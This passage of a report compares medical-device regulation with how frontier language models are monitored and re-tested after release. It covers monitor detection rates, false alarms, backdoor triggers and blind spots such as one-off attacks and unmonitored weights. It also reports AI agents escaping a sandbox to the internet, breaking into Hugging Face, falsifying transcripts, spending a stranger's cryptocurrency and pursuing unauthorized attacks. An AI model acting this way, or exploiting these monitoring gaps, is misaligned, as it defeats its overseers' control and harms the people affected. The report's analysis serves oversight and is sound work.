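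Regulators in China and Japan also tend to approve locked versions, according to *A decade of review in global regulation and research of artificial intelligence* (2025). *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* (2026) notes that in Europe, the cost of a new assessment after each substantial change often leads manufacturers to sell a static model. *AEGIS* (2026) reports that marketed AI devices are still generally locked.

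The FDA had authorized about 1,450 AI-enabled devices by June 2026. Most are for radiology, cardiology or neurology, and most reached the market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This route does not require the manufacturer to test the device prospectively on patients.

### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) compared a list of 950 AI-enabled devices with the FDA's recall records in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of the devices (6.3 percent), for a total of 182 recalls. Diagnostic or measurement errors caused 109 of these. An estimated 3.4 percent of devices had a recall within a year of clearance and 8.2 percent within five years, so about two fifths of the five-year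 risk fell in the first year.

The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm these numbers, but a newer study using separately assembled data found a similar share. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices until August 2024, by which time manufacturers had recalled 43 (4.8 percent). Half of these recalls came within 458 days of authorization.

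Both studies link recalls to a lack of clinical validation, meaning the manufacturer reported no test of the device on patients or their data. In the newer study, manufacturers recalled 2.6 percent of devices with a clinical performance study and 7.8 percent of those without one. Lee and colleagues estimate that the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high without validation, after adjusting for the type of manufacturer, the year of clearance and the medical specialty.

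They did not adjust for whether the device included hardware, although in Ren and colleagues' data, manufacturers recalled 12.1 percent of products that combined software with hardware and only 2.1 percent of stand-alone software. When Ren and colleagues adjusted for this and other characteristics, the threefold gap shrank. For a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems, they estimate a one-year recall risk of 3.7 percent with a clinical study and 4.9 percent without one, and the ranges of uncertainty overlap almost entirely. Their model may also adjust too much, because it includes problems reported after approval. If weak validation leads to such problems, and they lead to recalls, adjusting for them hides part of the effect of weak validation. The evidence is consistent with clinical testing preventing some recalls, but it doesn't show how many.

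Both recall rates are closer to the probability that an approved product has a flaw than to the miss rate of FDA review, which can't be calculated without knowing how many flawed devices the agency turned away and how many are still on sale. The recall rates can overstate the probability of a flaw in the algorithm because some recalls concern unrelated physical hazards. They can also understate it. *AEGIS* points out that the FDA's adverse event database can't capture a gradual loss of accuracy, because that isn't a reportable event.

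Whether anyone notices a fault probably also depends on how many people use the device. Publicly traded companies made 53 percent of the devices that Lee and colleagues studied but accounted for 92 percent of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. The companies' products may also have more users who could notice a fault.

### The Epic sepsis model

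Recall statistics show little about how a flaw gets past an evaluation. One well-documented case is a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Epic Systems, which sells medical records software to more than half of American hospitals and health systems, built the model from over 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation. It released the model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model calculates a risk score for each patient every 15 minutes.

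Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it, where guessing would give 0.5. Hospitals' assurance came from Epic's own information sheet, which makes the case closer to general-purpose AI than to a device that a regulator has examined. Under US law, some software that advises clinicians is not a medical device, and the FDA does not review it.

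In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), University of Michigan researchers report that the model had an AUROC of 0.63 on 38,455 stays at their own hospital system. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, or 67 percent. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, of which 843 involved sepsis, so staff responding to each patient's first alert would have had to examine about eight patients to find one case. The model identified only 183 stays in which a patient with sepsis had not received timely antibiotics.

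The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap largely to different definitions of success. Epic had used billing codes to decide which patients had sepsis, although hospitals bill inconsistently. It had also dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician acted, such as by ordering antibiotics or lab work. A model developed this way learns partly to recognize doctors' suspicions, and this one also took antibiotics as an input. It is least useful for patients whom doctors have overlooked, the ones a warning could help most. Michigan's researchers used a definition closer to official ones and excluded scores that came after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used an imprecise definition. More tests under the same definition would have produced the same reassuring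 result, much as more user ratings would have for the sycophantic GPT-4o.

*A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (2026) combines studies covering 922,754 patients and finds an AUROC of 0.65, so Michigan was not an outlier. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites validations ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83, the top of Epic's range. A hospital therefore had to test the model on its own patients to learn whether the published figure held for them.

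Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own past data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. At all four, it did better than the original, whose AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The table gives the new version's results with each system's alert threshold set to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases.

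| Health system | AUROC | Score that triggers an alert | Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

Most alerts were still false, and the threshold that worked at Emory would have caught far fewer cases at Michigan. Local tuning helps explain how the new version can perform well at different hospitals, but it also means that they no longer run the same model. Wong and colleagues can't tell how well the new version works without tuning, because all four health systems had tuned it.

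In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study and three years after Epic offered a replacement, 95 health care organizations were using the new version and more than 100 still used the original, according to Epic. The original may work acceptably at some of those organizations. But finding a flaw and releasing a better model did not take the original out of use, because each organization had to decide to switch.

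### Safety problems in approved medicines

A medicine is fixed more firmly than any algorithm, and regulators usually require trials in people before approving one, but serious risks often come to light later. In *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, Downing, Shah and colleagues (2017) followed all 222 new medicines that the FDA approved from 2001 through 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. They counted withdrawals for safety reasons, new boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a label) and FDA safety communications. They found 123 such events, affecting 71 medicines, or 32 percent. For those medicines, the median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years.

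One reason is that the trials are small and short. Most of the pivotal trials behind FDA approvals enroll fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist's report on the study. By the rule of three, a trial in which none of 1,000 patients suffers a particular harm is compatible with a rate of up to 3 in 1,000, or 3,000 cases among a million patients. A harm that takes two years to develop will not appear in a six-month trial of any size.

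Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals. Most of the others changed what doctors and patients knew about a medicine that stayed on sale, so the drug study does not show that the FDA should have rejected a third of these medicines. It also does not show that AI devices, with recall rates of about 5 percent, are safer, because it counted warnings as well as withdrawals and followed its products for much longer.

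Events were 2.2 times as frequent for medicines that received accelerated approval, which rests on earlier and less direct evidence of benefit, and 1.9 times as frequent for those approved close to the FDA's deadline for a decision. They were less than half as frequent when the review took under 200 days, perhaps because the FDA reviews the most straightforward applications fastest. Downing and colleagues found associations, which don't show that more time or evidence would have prevented the events.

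A newer study, *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* (2026), found later safety actions for 36 of 52 cancer drugs, or 69 percent. This count includes ordinary additions to the warnings on a label, which affected 33 of the drugs. The 2017 study left these out, so its rate, which was less than half as high, is not directly comparable.

### Whether to lock or to monitor

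In *Algorithms on Regulatory Lockdown in Medicine* (2019), the legal scholars and data scientists Babic, Gerke and colleagues argue that focusing on whether an algorithm is locked or adaptive overlooks the main risks of medical AI. The "update problem" is their name for the question of whether to authorize only the submitted version. They think this question matters less than how a system performs as its surroundings change, and they propose that regulators and developers cooperate on continuous monitoring.

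They identify three sources of risk. Let x be a patient's data and y whether the patient has the disease. Covariate shift is a change in P(x), the mix of patients, as when a model developed in one city moves to a hospital with older patients. Concept drift is a change in P(y | x), the chance of disease given the same data. For example, a new virus could change what a fever implies. Instability means a model can give very different results for patients who hardly differ. Locking a model keeps its answer to each x the same but prevents none of these problems, and a locked model may be unable to adjust to the first two.

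Others agree at least in part. *What Makes Artificial Intelligence Exceptional in Health Technology Assessment?* (2021) argues that locked algorithms are not inherently safer than adaptive ones and could do more harm if they keep applying lessons from outdated data. The case for locking is that it provides certainty about which product is on the market. *A decade of review* acknowledges that benefit but counts the lost ability to improve as a drawback. The FDA's 2019 proposal already included monitoring in real use as part of a scheme for products that change, but the argument of Babic and colleagues applies equally to products that stay fixed.

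The Epic case fits this argument only partly. Differences between hospitals look like covariate shift, but the misleading definition of sepsis was there from the start. Continuous monitoring under the same definition would have kept showing good results. An outside group exposed the problem by using its own definition and its own data.

A model in use can also change the data used to monitor it. When a sepsis alert prompts a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, those orders help classify the patient as having sepsis, which makes the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues found no jump in recorded sepsis after hospitals introduced the new version, which suggests the effect was small in their study. They note, however, that the problem has no standard solution.

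The same scholars took their argument further in *The need for a system view to regulate artificial intelligence/machine learning-based software* (2020), proposing that regulators assess the whole system, including the people who use the algorithm. They conceded that this would make reviewing updates even harder. The recall data lend some support to their proposal. Of the 43 recalled devices in the study by Ren and colleagues, 12 had reports of problems with how people used them, slightly more than had reports of software faults.

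In September 2025, the FDA asked for public comments on how to measure the real-world performance of medical AI. Congress has told the agency to report whether it needs new legal powers to oversee devices after deployment. Some stakeholders believe its existing powers are enough, according to the Congressional Research Service.

### Approving changes in advance

The FDA has developed a compromise between locking and continuous learning. In a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer describes how it intends to change a device after authorization. The agency reviews the plan along with the original application, and the manufacturer can then make the listed changes without applying again. The agency outlined the idea in its 2019 paper, Congress gave it a legal basis in 2022, and the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current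 guidance for AI. A plan should also explain how the manufacturer will develop and validate the changes and what effects they are likely to have, and it commits the manufacturer to a standard that each new version must meet.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (2026) describes how the manufacturer of Fibresolve, software that helps diagnose a scarring disease of the lungs, retrained its model under a plan that the FDA had approved with the original device. The new version had to meet the accuracy targets set for the original on a test set containing no patients from the training data. It also had to do no worse than the old version in subgroups of patients. Both versions are locked, so the product is a series of frozen models, and each new one must pass testing before it replaces the last.

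Few manufacturers use these plans. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found them for 43 of 794 AI-enabled devices authorized from 2023 to 2025, or 5.4 percent. Dabek and colleagues called the low uptake a possible missed opportunity but could not identify what was holding manufacturers back. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025) gives a higher figure for a different sample, 28 of 168 devices authorized in 2024, or 16.7 percent.

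The plans also don't give blanket permission for autonomous learning, new uses or unrestricted replacement of the model, according to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* (2026). A proposed reform would add such plans to Europe's device rules, but *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* objects that they cover only changes a manufacturer can foresee when it applies. A plan to retrain on new scans might happen to correct a flaw the evaluation missed, but a manufacturer can't plan a specific repair for a problem it hasn't discovered.

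### How far the comparison with language models goes

The medical record supports the general worry about frozen models. Regulators and developers approved fixed products on limited evidence, and problems with some of them emerged months or years later. The Epic model also shows that a developer can honestly report good results while measuring the wrong thing. However, the numbers don't apply to generative models. The FDA did not appear to have authorized any generative AI device by June 2026, so the recall studies almost entirely cover systems that classify images or calculate risks.

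Those systems have narrow uses. A device that checks brain scans for bleeding takes one kind of input and does one task, so a regulator can specify in advance which patients it should work for. People may use a general-purpose model for tasks as different as writing code and getting medical advice. If each use independently had a 5 percent chance of a serious flaw, a model with 20 uses would have a 64 percent chance of at least one, compared with 5 percent for a device with a single use. Independence is a crude assumption, since flaws in one model may have a common cause, but more uses still give evaluators more chances to miss a flaw.

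Medical outcomes are also easier to measure. Doctors can usually establish eventually whether a patient had sepsis, even if they disagree about when it began. This made it possible to calculate that Epic's model missed 67 percent of sepsis cases at Michigan. A similar failure rate in a chatbot might be impossible to measure, because there is often no comparable record of whether its advice was harmful or whether a program it wrote contains a security hole.

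A drug or a sepsis model also can't detect that it is being tested. Its trial results may still differ from ordinary use, because the trial may enroll unusual patients and doctors may behave differently while researchers are watching. Regulators can try to make the trial more informative by making it larger, longer and more like ordinary care. Those steps may fail for a language model if it still detects the test and changes its behavior.

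Language model developers can test much faster than drug companies and can replace a hosted model within a day. But a flaw that takes about four years to discover, the typical delay before a drug warning, may not be found until after the developer has retired the hosted model, and people may still be running any published copies by then.

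## What monitoring after approval can catch

How soon someone discovers a flaw in an approved product depends on how often the flaw appears and how easy it is to recognize. A popular language model gets so much use that even a rare flaw appears often. A flaw that appears once in a million uses probably won't appear in 10,000 tests, but at 10 million uses a day it will appear about ten times a day. Monitoring is meant to catch some of those cases.

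### What developers watch

Developers can monitor a model's outputs by having another AI model read each conversation and flag the suspicious ones. If the model works as an agent, they can also record its actions, such as the commands it runs, the files it deletes and the internet addresses it contacts. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can read that too. Developers with access to the weights can add probes that check the model's internal activity for warning signs. They can also learn of problems from user complaints and from incidents that other organizations report.

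The cause of CodeBot's missing refund check affects which of these would expose it. If CodeBot skips tedious work and then reports the job complete, its written reasoning may reveal this, and so may a log showing that it never ran the security tests. If it gets the older payment library wrong because its training data contained few good examples, its reasoning will probably look normal, and the first sign might be a complaint from a shop that has paid refunds to strangers.

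After an alert, someone has to decide whether the problem is real and whether it comes from the weights or the system around them. Freezing helps because investigators can run the same input through the same weights many times and measure how often the model fails. While the developer prepares to restore an older checkpoint, train a new one or withdraw the model, it can limit the harm with a filter or a new system prompt, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic GPT-4o. If the developer has kept records, it can also search them for earlier cases and warn the people affected.

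### How long a rare flaw can go unnoticed

Suppose a monitor flags one in ten of the cases in which the flaw shows. With ten cases a day, it will flag about one a day. More generally, let N be the number of uses per day, p the share of uses in which the flaw shows, and d the share of those cases that the monitor flags. If the cases occur independently, the chance of at least one correct flag within t days is

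1 − e^(−Npdt).

This reaches 95 percent when Npdt is about 3, for the same reason that 3 appears in the rule of three. The table shows how long that takes with 10 million uses a day.

| How often the flaw shows | Share of cases flagged | Correct flags per day | Time for a 95% chance of a flag | Cases in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million uses | 50% | 5 | 14 hours | 6 |
| 1 in 1 million uses | 10% | 1 | 3 days | 30 |
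| 1 in 1 million uses | 1% | 0.1 | 30 days | 300 |
| 1 in 100 million uses | 10% | 0.01 | 300 days | 30 |

Even a poor monitor can therefore find a recurring flaw quickly if the model is popular. The last column depends only on d, so although the first flag will take longer for a less popular model, about as many people will have encountered the flaw by then.

The value of d depends on how much use the developer can see, how much of that it reviews, and how often it recognizes the flaw in the cases it reviews. If the developer can see half of all use, reviews 40 percent of what it can see, and recognizes the flaw in half of the cases it reviews, d is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 10 percent. A perfect reviewer who reads a random 1 percent of conversations catches only 1 percent of cases, the same rate as in the third row of the table.

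### False alarms and published detection rates

A correct flag is useful only if reviewers can find it among the false ones. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, October 2026) describes a monitor that Anthropic uses to find people misusing Claude. After each answer, the same model receives a short instruction to assess the conversation. Its assessment covers whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves and how urgently a person should review it. On Claude Fable 5, this method flagged 78 percent of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94 percent of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1 percent.

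If a monitor for CodeBot performed equally well, it would flag about eight of the ten daily cases. It would also raise about 100,000 false alarms a day, or roughly 13,000 for every real case it flagged. If each alarm took five minutes to check, the developer would need more than 1,000 people working eight-hour days. The urgency scores would help reviewers decide where to start, but a missing refund check in otherwise normal code might not score highly.

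The 78 percent figure also measures agreement with another classifier, which may overlook harmful conversations. Recognizing a malicious request is a different task from recognizing a flaw in the model's own work. A model that hasn't learned that an old library requires an ownership check may leave the check out and then miss the omission when asked to assess its answer. Even so, Zhang and colleagues report that since June the method has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods missed.

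Developers can reduce false alarms by putting several monitors in sequence. Suppose each of three monitors keeps 78 percent of the real cases it receives and 1 percent of the false ones. The 100,000 false alarms left by the first monitor fall to 1,000 after the second and 10 after the third, while the original ten real cases fall to about five. A person could easily check those 15 alerts a day. But this result depends on the monitors making independent mistakes, and three models trained on similar data may all flag the same harmless conversation or miss the same flaw. The first monitor's detection rate is also not enough to judge the whole system, because later monitors can discard real cases that the first one caught.

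An earlier monitor at OpenAI produced a manageable number of alerts. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, it reviewed the company's internal coding agents within 30 minutes of each interaction. Over five months and tens of millions of agent runs, it raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, or around seven a day. Many came from staff deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which covers behavior such as coherent scheming. This is only mildly reassuring because the figures don't include a miss rate, and a monitor that could not recognize scheming would have produced the same record.

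### What OpenAI and Anthropic run

OpenAI now monitors its internal traffic in layers. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes, a model that reviews conversations, an agent that investigates suspicious ones, a further automated investigation and finally a human response. The company tests this system on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and samples of current traffic. Recorded incidents are a biased test because they include only those that somebody noticed. Simulated attacks are informative only if real ones would look similar.

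OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company's reliance on monitoring changes between training and release, and the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 gives a detailed account in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). During research and internal use, OpenAI monitors everything its most advanced models do. Before a release, it reviews the alerts from internal use for signs that the model's behavior has changed. After a release, AI agents and people also investigate past use for cyberattacks, work on biological weapons, attempts to copy the model, and misbehavior by the model itself.

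These later investigations can combine evidence from many accounts. A missing refund check in one program looks like an ordinary mistake, but the same omission in programs written for ten companies that use the same library points to a flaw in the model.

Monitoring can catch a problem within minutes, as it did in one case from September 2026. An agent in training that was supposed to have no internet access exploited a configuration error to send questions to an outside chatbot. The monitor detected this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the work after two and a half hours, then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until October 1 while it investigated and added two more barriers. For research work, the company can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, 日本時事新聞 reports. That doesn't include the time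 people need to notice a problem and decide to give the order.

Monitoring also helps only when it is running. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, the company's monitor for written reasoning was off. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that the monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the intrusion. This is the company's own estimate, but it suggests that the problem was a lack of coverage rather than a flaw in the method.

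However, models' written reasoning may become less useful for monitoring. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues found that reading it is effective for detecting misbehavior, but warned that changes in training or further scaling might make this less effective. Britain's AI Security Institute has since seen signs of this in its pre-release tests. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make models easy to monitor are weakening. Transcripts can also be unreliable. Henry notes that METR, investigating the Hugging Face incident, found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 percent of the transcripts it evaluated.

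Anthropic has responded by working more on monitoring models' internal activity. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic's researchers have had some success translating a model's internal activity into text, and the company already bases some of its production monitors on such tools. But Lindsey cautions that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. They could catch some cases that other monitors miss, which would raise d, but certifiers have no published estimate of the increase.

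OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire will independently evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring systems. If the evaluators publish miss rates and false-alarm rates for the whole sequence of monitors, readers can do the calculations above with real numbers.

### Gaps in current practice

Most organizations that use AI have nothing as elaborate as OpenAI's system. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and reviewed 87 papers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4, presents the results. It divides monitoring into six kinds, which cover whether a system works as intended, runs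 reliably, serves its users well, resists attack, complies with the law and has good effects on society. The evidence is expert opinion and earlier literature, so the report identifies problems but doesn't measure how common they are.

Participants said every kind of monitoring lacked trusted standards. They were often unsure what to measure, and some did not know what to do after detecting an anomaly, which could make even good detection useless. If CodeBot's monitor flags a missing refund check every day but nobody is assigned to investigate, the flaw goes unfixed.

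Information also gets lost between companies. A developer may not know how a customer uses its model unless the customer monitors that use and shares the results. The customer usually can't see the training data or the model's internal activity. Rao and colleagues found that incident databases each use their own criteria, that no central body collects reports, and that attention tends to follow news coverage. Ten companies could each discover the missing refund check, fix their own programs, and never learn that they had found the same flaw. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* is an attempt to share more, but it is voluntary.

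Privacy limits what developers can examine. Logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and business customers often have contracts that keep their conversations confidential. A company's own privacy rules can also limit access, as Anthropic's did in 2025. A developer can study summaries of many conversations instead of individual ones, but summaries omit detail. A summary might show that thousands of people asked for help with payment software, but not that some of the code lacked a refund check.

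Review also takes computing power and staff time. Anthropic's self-assessment adds little computation because the conversation is already in memory and the model has to write only a few more words. A separate reviewer has to process the whole conversation again, and human reviewers can't keep up with a model used millions of times a day. Participants in the NIST workshops also mentioned competitive pressure, paperwork and a shortage of trained staff. These constraints lower the share of use that developers review, and d falls in the same proportion.

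### Where more use does not help

The table applies to flaws that keep appearing, which a monitor may catch tomorrow if it misses them today. But an attacker who has planted a backdoor in CodeBot might use it only once, against a single bank. If the monitor flags one such case in ten, the attack has a 90 percent chance of going unnoticed, however many harmless conversations the system handles that day.

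Detection may also come too late. If d is 10 percent, the monitor first flags the flaw on its tenth occurrence, on average. Even a monitor that flags every case does so only after the case has happened, so it can't prevent the first one. If the flaw is a missing refund check, a shop may lose some money. If an agent has deleted the only copy of a company's records, the alert can protect other customers but won't bring the records back.

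To prevent the first harm, a monitor has to judge an action before it happens. OpenAI asks most employees who use its coding tool Codex to run it with a reviewer that sends potentially dangerous actions back to the user, according to 日本時事新聞. False alarms are more disruptive here because each one interrupts legitimate work. With a false alarm rate of 1 percent, a monitor that checked all 10 million daily uses would wrongly interrupt 100,000 of them.

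Some harm goes unrecognized by everyone who sees it. If neither the reviewing model nor the customers know that the payment library needs an ownership check, d is zero, and even a year of heavy use won't produce an alert about the missing check. Monitoring the Epic sepsis model under its original definition would have failed for a similar reason. Advice that is slightly worse than it should be may be even harder to recognize, because no single answer is clearly wrong. To detect it, developers would have to compare outcomes for many users, and they rarely learn what happened after a conversation ended.

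Finally, weights may run where nobody can monitor them. If three quarters of CodeBot's use took place on customers' own computers and they shared no data, d could not exceed 25 percent. For a flaw that appeared only on those computers, d would be zero. This could happen if only banks used the old payment library and all of them kept their code on private machines. When anyone can download the weights, the developer has to rely on outsiders who happen to notice a flaw and report it.

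### Supplying the examples that evaluators lacked

When monitoring catches a flaw, evaluators gain an input that triggers it. Before release, they might have needed three million random tests for a good chance of seeing CodeBot omit the refund check. After one flagged conversation, they know which payment library is involved and can write a hundred requests that use it. Even if CodeBot omitted the check in only 3 percent of those cases, they would have a 95 percent chance of seeing the flaw at least once.

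Monitoring of this kind led to OpenAI's new evaluations for its internal long-task model. Thezvi's *openai shares some alignment problems* quotes the company's explanation that its existing evaluations had missed the behavior, and that it restored access, under continued monitoring, only after strengthening the model and its safeguards.

Investigators can also remove one sentence at a time from a flagged input and rerun the frozen model. They may find that the bad behavior disappears only when a particular phrase is missing. This works well for a backdoor with a simple trigger. For a more complicated rule, they may need many examples, and the defender in Kaneko's proof needs as many as the attacker used. Some of Kaneko's experiments used 10,000 triggers. A monitor that flagged one case a day would take about 27 years to collect that many, although searching stored conversations for similar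 inputs could speed this up.

A backdoor that checks for a digital signature would resist this kind of analysis, because almost any edit to the file would invalidate the signature and keep the backdoor from activating. But investigators could still give the original file to the frozen model and watch it skip the refund check again. One captured trigger would therefore prove that the certified weights contain a backdoor that no efficient search before release could have activated.

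Evaluators get only the examples that the monitor recognized, so a new test set built from them will miss the same kinds of failures the monitor misses. Training the next model on all the flagged cases may also teach it to avoid the monitor without removing the flaw. A developer can check for this by keeping some flagged cases out of training and using them only to test the new checkpoint.

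## Re-testing on a schedule or after a change

Re-certification means evaluating an approved model again, on a schedule or after a stated event, with the power to withdraw approval. If the weights are frozen, the new evaluation tests the same model as the old one. The result can differ by chance, or because something outside the weights has changed. Evaluators may have a better method, someone may have reported an incident, or people may be using the model differently.

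### What repeating the same test adds

Suppose evaluators test an approved CodeBot every six months with a method that finds flaws of a certain kind 37 percent of the time, which is roughly how often an AI investigator limited to chat succeeded on AuditBench. If the rounds are independent, the probability that such a flaw is still undetected after n rounds is 0.63ⁿ. Finding it takes an average of 2.7 rounds (1/0.37), or about 16 months. For a 95 percent chance of finding it, evaluators need seven rounds, or three and a half years.

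Rounds are unlikely to be independent when neither the test nor the weights have changed. At the other extreme, the method might find the same 37 percent of flaws every time and never find the rest, so later rounds would add nothing. In a more realistic case between the two, half of all flaws are easy to find, with a 70 percent chance of detection per round, and half are hard, with a 4 percent chance. The first round still finds 37 percent of flaws on average, but most of the easy ones are soon found, and the average wait rises to more than six and a half years.

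| Months since approval | Undetected if rounds are independent | Undetected if half the flaws are hard | Undetected if every round misses the same flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| 12 | 40% | 51% | 63% |
| 18 | 25% | 46% | 63% |
| 24 | 16% | 43% | 63% |
| 36 | 6% | 39% | 63% |

Even if test rounds are independent, that is a poor reason to spread them over a schedule. The weights are the same in January and July, so evaluators who expect seven rounds to find the flaw could run all seven before release and spare users three and a half years of exposure to it. Repeated testing also makes it more likely that a sound model will trigger a false alarm. If each round has an independent 5 percent chance of a false alarm, a sound model has about a 26 percent chance of at least one in six rounds.

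Many models will not stay in service long enough for this schedule to work. A hosted model that the developer retires after a year gets one re-test, with a 37 percent chance of finding the flaw. One that stays for two years gets three, which raises the chance to 75 percent if the rounds are independent. Leading developers now release new versions faster than that. Anthropic reported on Mythos 5 in June 2026 and had released Mythos 5.2 by November. But an old version may stay in use after a new one is released. More than 100 health care organizations were still using Epic's original sepsis model seven years after its release, and published weights have no retirement date. The new version may also have the old flaw, as Mythos 5.1 did in Anthropic's simulated hacking exercises.

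### What makes a second look worthwhile

Mythos 5 also shows that a new method can reveal a problem in unchanged weights. Anthropic's audits before release had missed the model's recklessness, but the exercise the company built after the incidents revealed it in most runs. The original audits, if repeated, would probably have missed it again.

Evaluators also have more time after release, because a re-test doesn't have to meet a launch date. Before a launch, outside reviewers have had anything from no access to more than 20 working days, and it is hard to design tests for a particular model in a few days.

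Evaluators can use an incident to decide where to look. During cybersecurity tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, models tried to get malicious code into outside software. A human maintainer noticed the code and refused to approve it, and the institute found no evidence of real harm. The institute had turned off the developer's filters, so the episode is weak evidence of how often ordinary users would see such behavior. But it was the first time the institute had seen risks of autonomy and deception so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. In October 2026, the institute published an investigation into why Mythos 5 had pursued an attack that nobody had authorized.

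A model may also need a new evaluation because its surroundings have changed. Suppose that in January CodeBot only suggests code, which a programmer reviews. In April its developer lets it install code directly on customers' live websites. The weights are identical and CodeBot omits the refund check as often as before, but now no programmer reviews the code before it goes live, so the omission can cost the shop money. Better tools can also make a model more capable without changing its weights. If evaluators found in January that CodeBot couldn't break into a network, that finding may no longer hold once CodeBot can search a database of known vulnerabilities and work for ten hours instead of ten minutes.

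### Fixed dates and triggers

The most useful re-tests follow an event, so it seems natural to test when one occurs. Waiting for a fixed date can allow many more failures. If tests are half-yearly and a new method appears at a random time, the next test will be three months away on average. If the method would reveal a flaw that shows up ten times a day, about 900 more cases will occur in the meantime.

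However, a trigger works only if somebody notices the event and admits that it counts. OpenAI took until September to discover that a model had spent money from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet in June. A developer that defines "incident" itself can also postpone a re-test by defining the word narrowly or by not looking hard for incidents. A fixed date makes such delays harder. Re-testing on a schedule also catches slow changes, such as a dozen small additions to CodeBot's tools, none important enough to trigger a review.

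Evaluators can combine the two approaches by using the fixed date to check which methods, incidents and uses are new since the last evaluation, and running a full evaluation only if they find something new to test. An earlier version of Anthropic's safety policy, from October 2024, had a rule of this type, which called for a new comprehensive assessment when a model had become notably more capable, or when six months' worth of fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out a model's abilities had accumulated.

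GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes something closer to permanent re-certification. Independent evaluators would have employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, assess it continuously, and publish detailed reports at least once a quarter. They would start with internal use, including how the developer monitors its own agents, what those agents are permitted to do, and how well aligned its models are. They could learn of an incident before the developer announced it, which removes much of the difficulty with triggers for re-testing. However, they might not have the power to withdraw anything. GovAI recommends clear procedures for escalating a concern, but the effect would depend heavily on who receives it and what that person can do.

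### A series of acceptable updates

When re-certification finds a flaw in the weights, the developer may train a new checkpoint, which needs its own approval. The old test results do not carry over automatically. Bakman and colleagues built models that passed safety tests but became unsafe after a single harmless-looking update. Repeating every test for every update is expensive, though, so it is tempting to check only that the new version is about as good as the last.

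Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, show how re-testing after each change can go wrong. They borrow the term "bio-creep" from drug development. If each new drug is allowed to be slightly worse than the previous one, a series of successful trials can lead to a drug that is much worse than the first. Feng and colleagues think the risk is greater for software because a manufacturer can change it quickly and easily.

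They simulated a diagnostic model whose manufacturer keeps proposing updates. An update was acceptable if neither the share of sick patients it identified (sensitivity) nor the share of healthy patients it cleared (specificity) was more than 5 percentage points worse than a reference model's, and at least one was better. In one simulation, each proposal was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the measure that got worse alternated from one proposal to the next. Each update is acceptable when compared with the one before, but two in a row lower both measures by 1.25 points.

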